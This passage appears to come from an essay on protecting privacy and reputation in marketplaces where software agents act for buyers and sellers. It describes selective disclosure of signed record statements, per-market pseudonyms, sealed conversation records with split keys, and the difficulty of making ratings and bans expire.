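**Selective disclosure** lets an agent prove one fact from a record without showing the rest. The marketplace divides a seller's record into separate statements, such as "more than 50 sales" and "no proven complaints this year". It adds a random number to each statement, computes a fingerprint of each combination and signs the list of fingerprints. The seller's delegate sends the buyer's agent the signed list, one statement and that statement's random number. The buyer's agent recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is on the list, but can't work out the other statements without their random numbers.

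The same method can prove, without naming the principal, that a delegate may spend up to $80. As Flanagan notes, a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. But if the signed list never changes, two shops can compare copies and recognise the same customer. More advanced signatures avoid this by producing a fresh proof each time. Protecting the choice to stay silent is harder. If most sellers show that they have no complaints against them, buyers will assume the worst about anyone who doesn't, so disclosure becomes compulsory in practice.

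**One pseudonym per person and market**, which Friedman and Resnick proposed as a defence against identity resets, would also help hide what someone does in one market from people in another. Software could combine a person's secret key with the name of a market, giving them one fixed pseudonym for selling bicycles and an unrelated one for buying medicine. However, a delivery address or payment card could link a person's pseudonyms, and a cheat banned from selling bicycles could start selling cars with a clean record. Because nobody could start again in the same market, a mistaken mark would also do more damage, making appeals and expiry more important.

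These methods protect the record but not the conversation. Alavi and Nozari found that buyers' agents revealed their principals' limits in conversation. They propose sending requests through an anonymising intermediary, rotating the profiles that agents use, or combining many customers' data. Each would make the shopping less personalised.

**Sealed records** would keep the whole conversation but encrypt it. The marketplace could split the key between itself, a consumer group and an arbitrator, so that any two of them could open a record after a complaint. Both sides would sign a fingerprint of the conversation when the deal closed, so neither could edit it later. Opening the record would settle whether the seller's delegate said the latch was sound. But buyers could not consult sealed records before a deal, so they would deter cheats only through penalties after a complaint.

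**Expiry** is the easiest of the four to promise but the hardest to enforce. Nobody can erase a rating from a public blockchain, though a scoring service can ignore old ones. A marketplace can delete a ban on schedule, but any buyer's delegate that saved a copy can keep refusing the seller for years, and the seller may never find out why.
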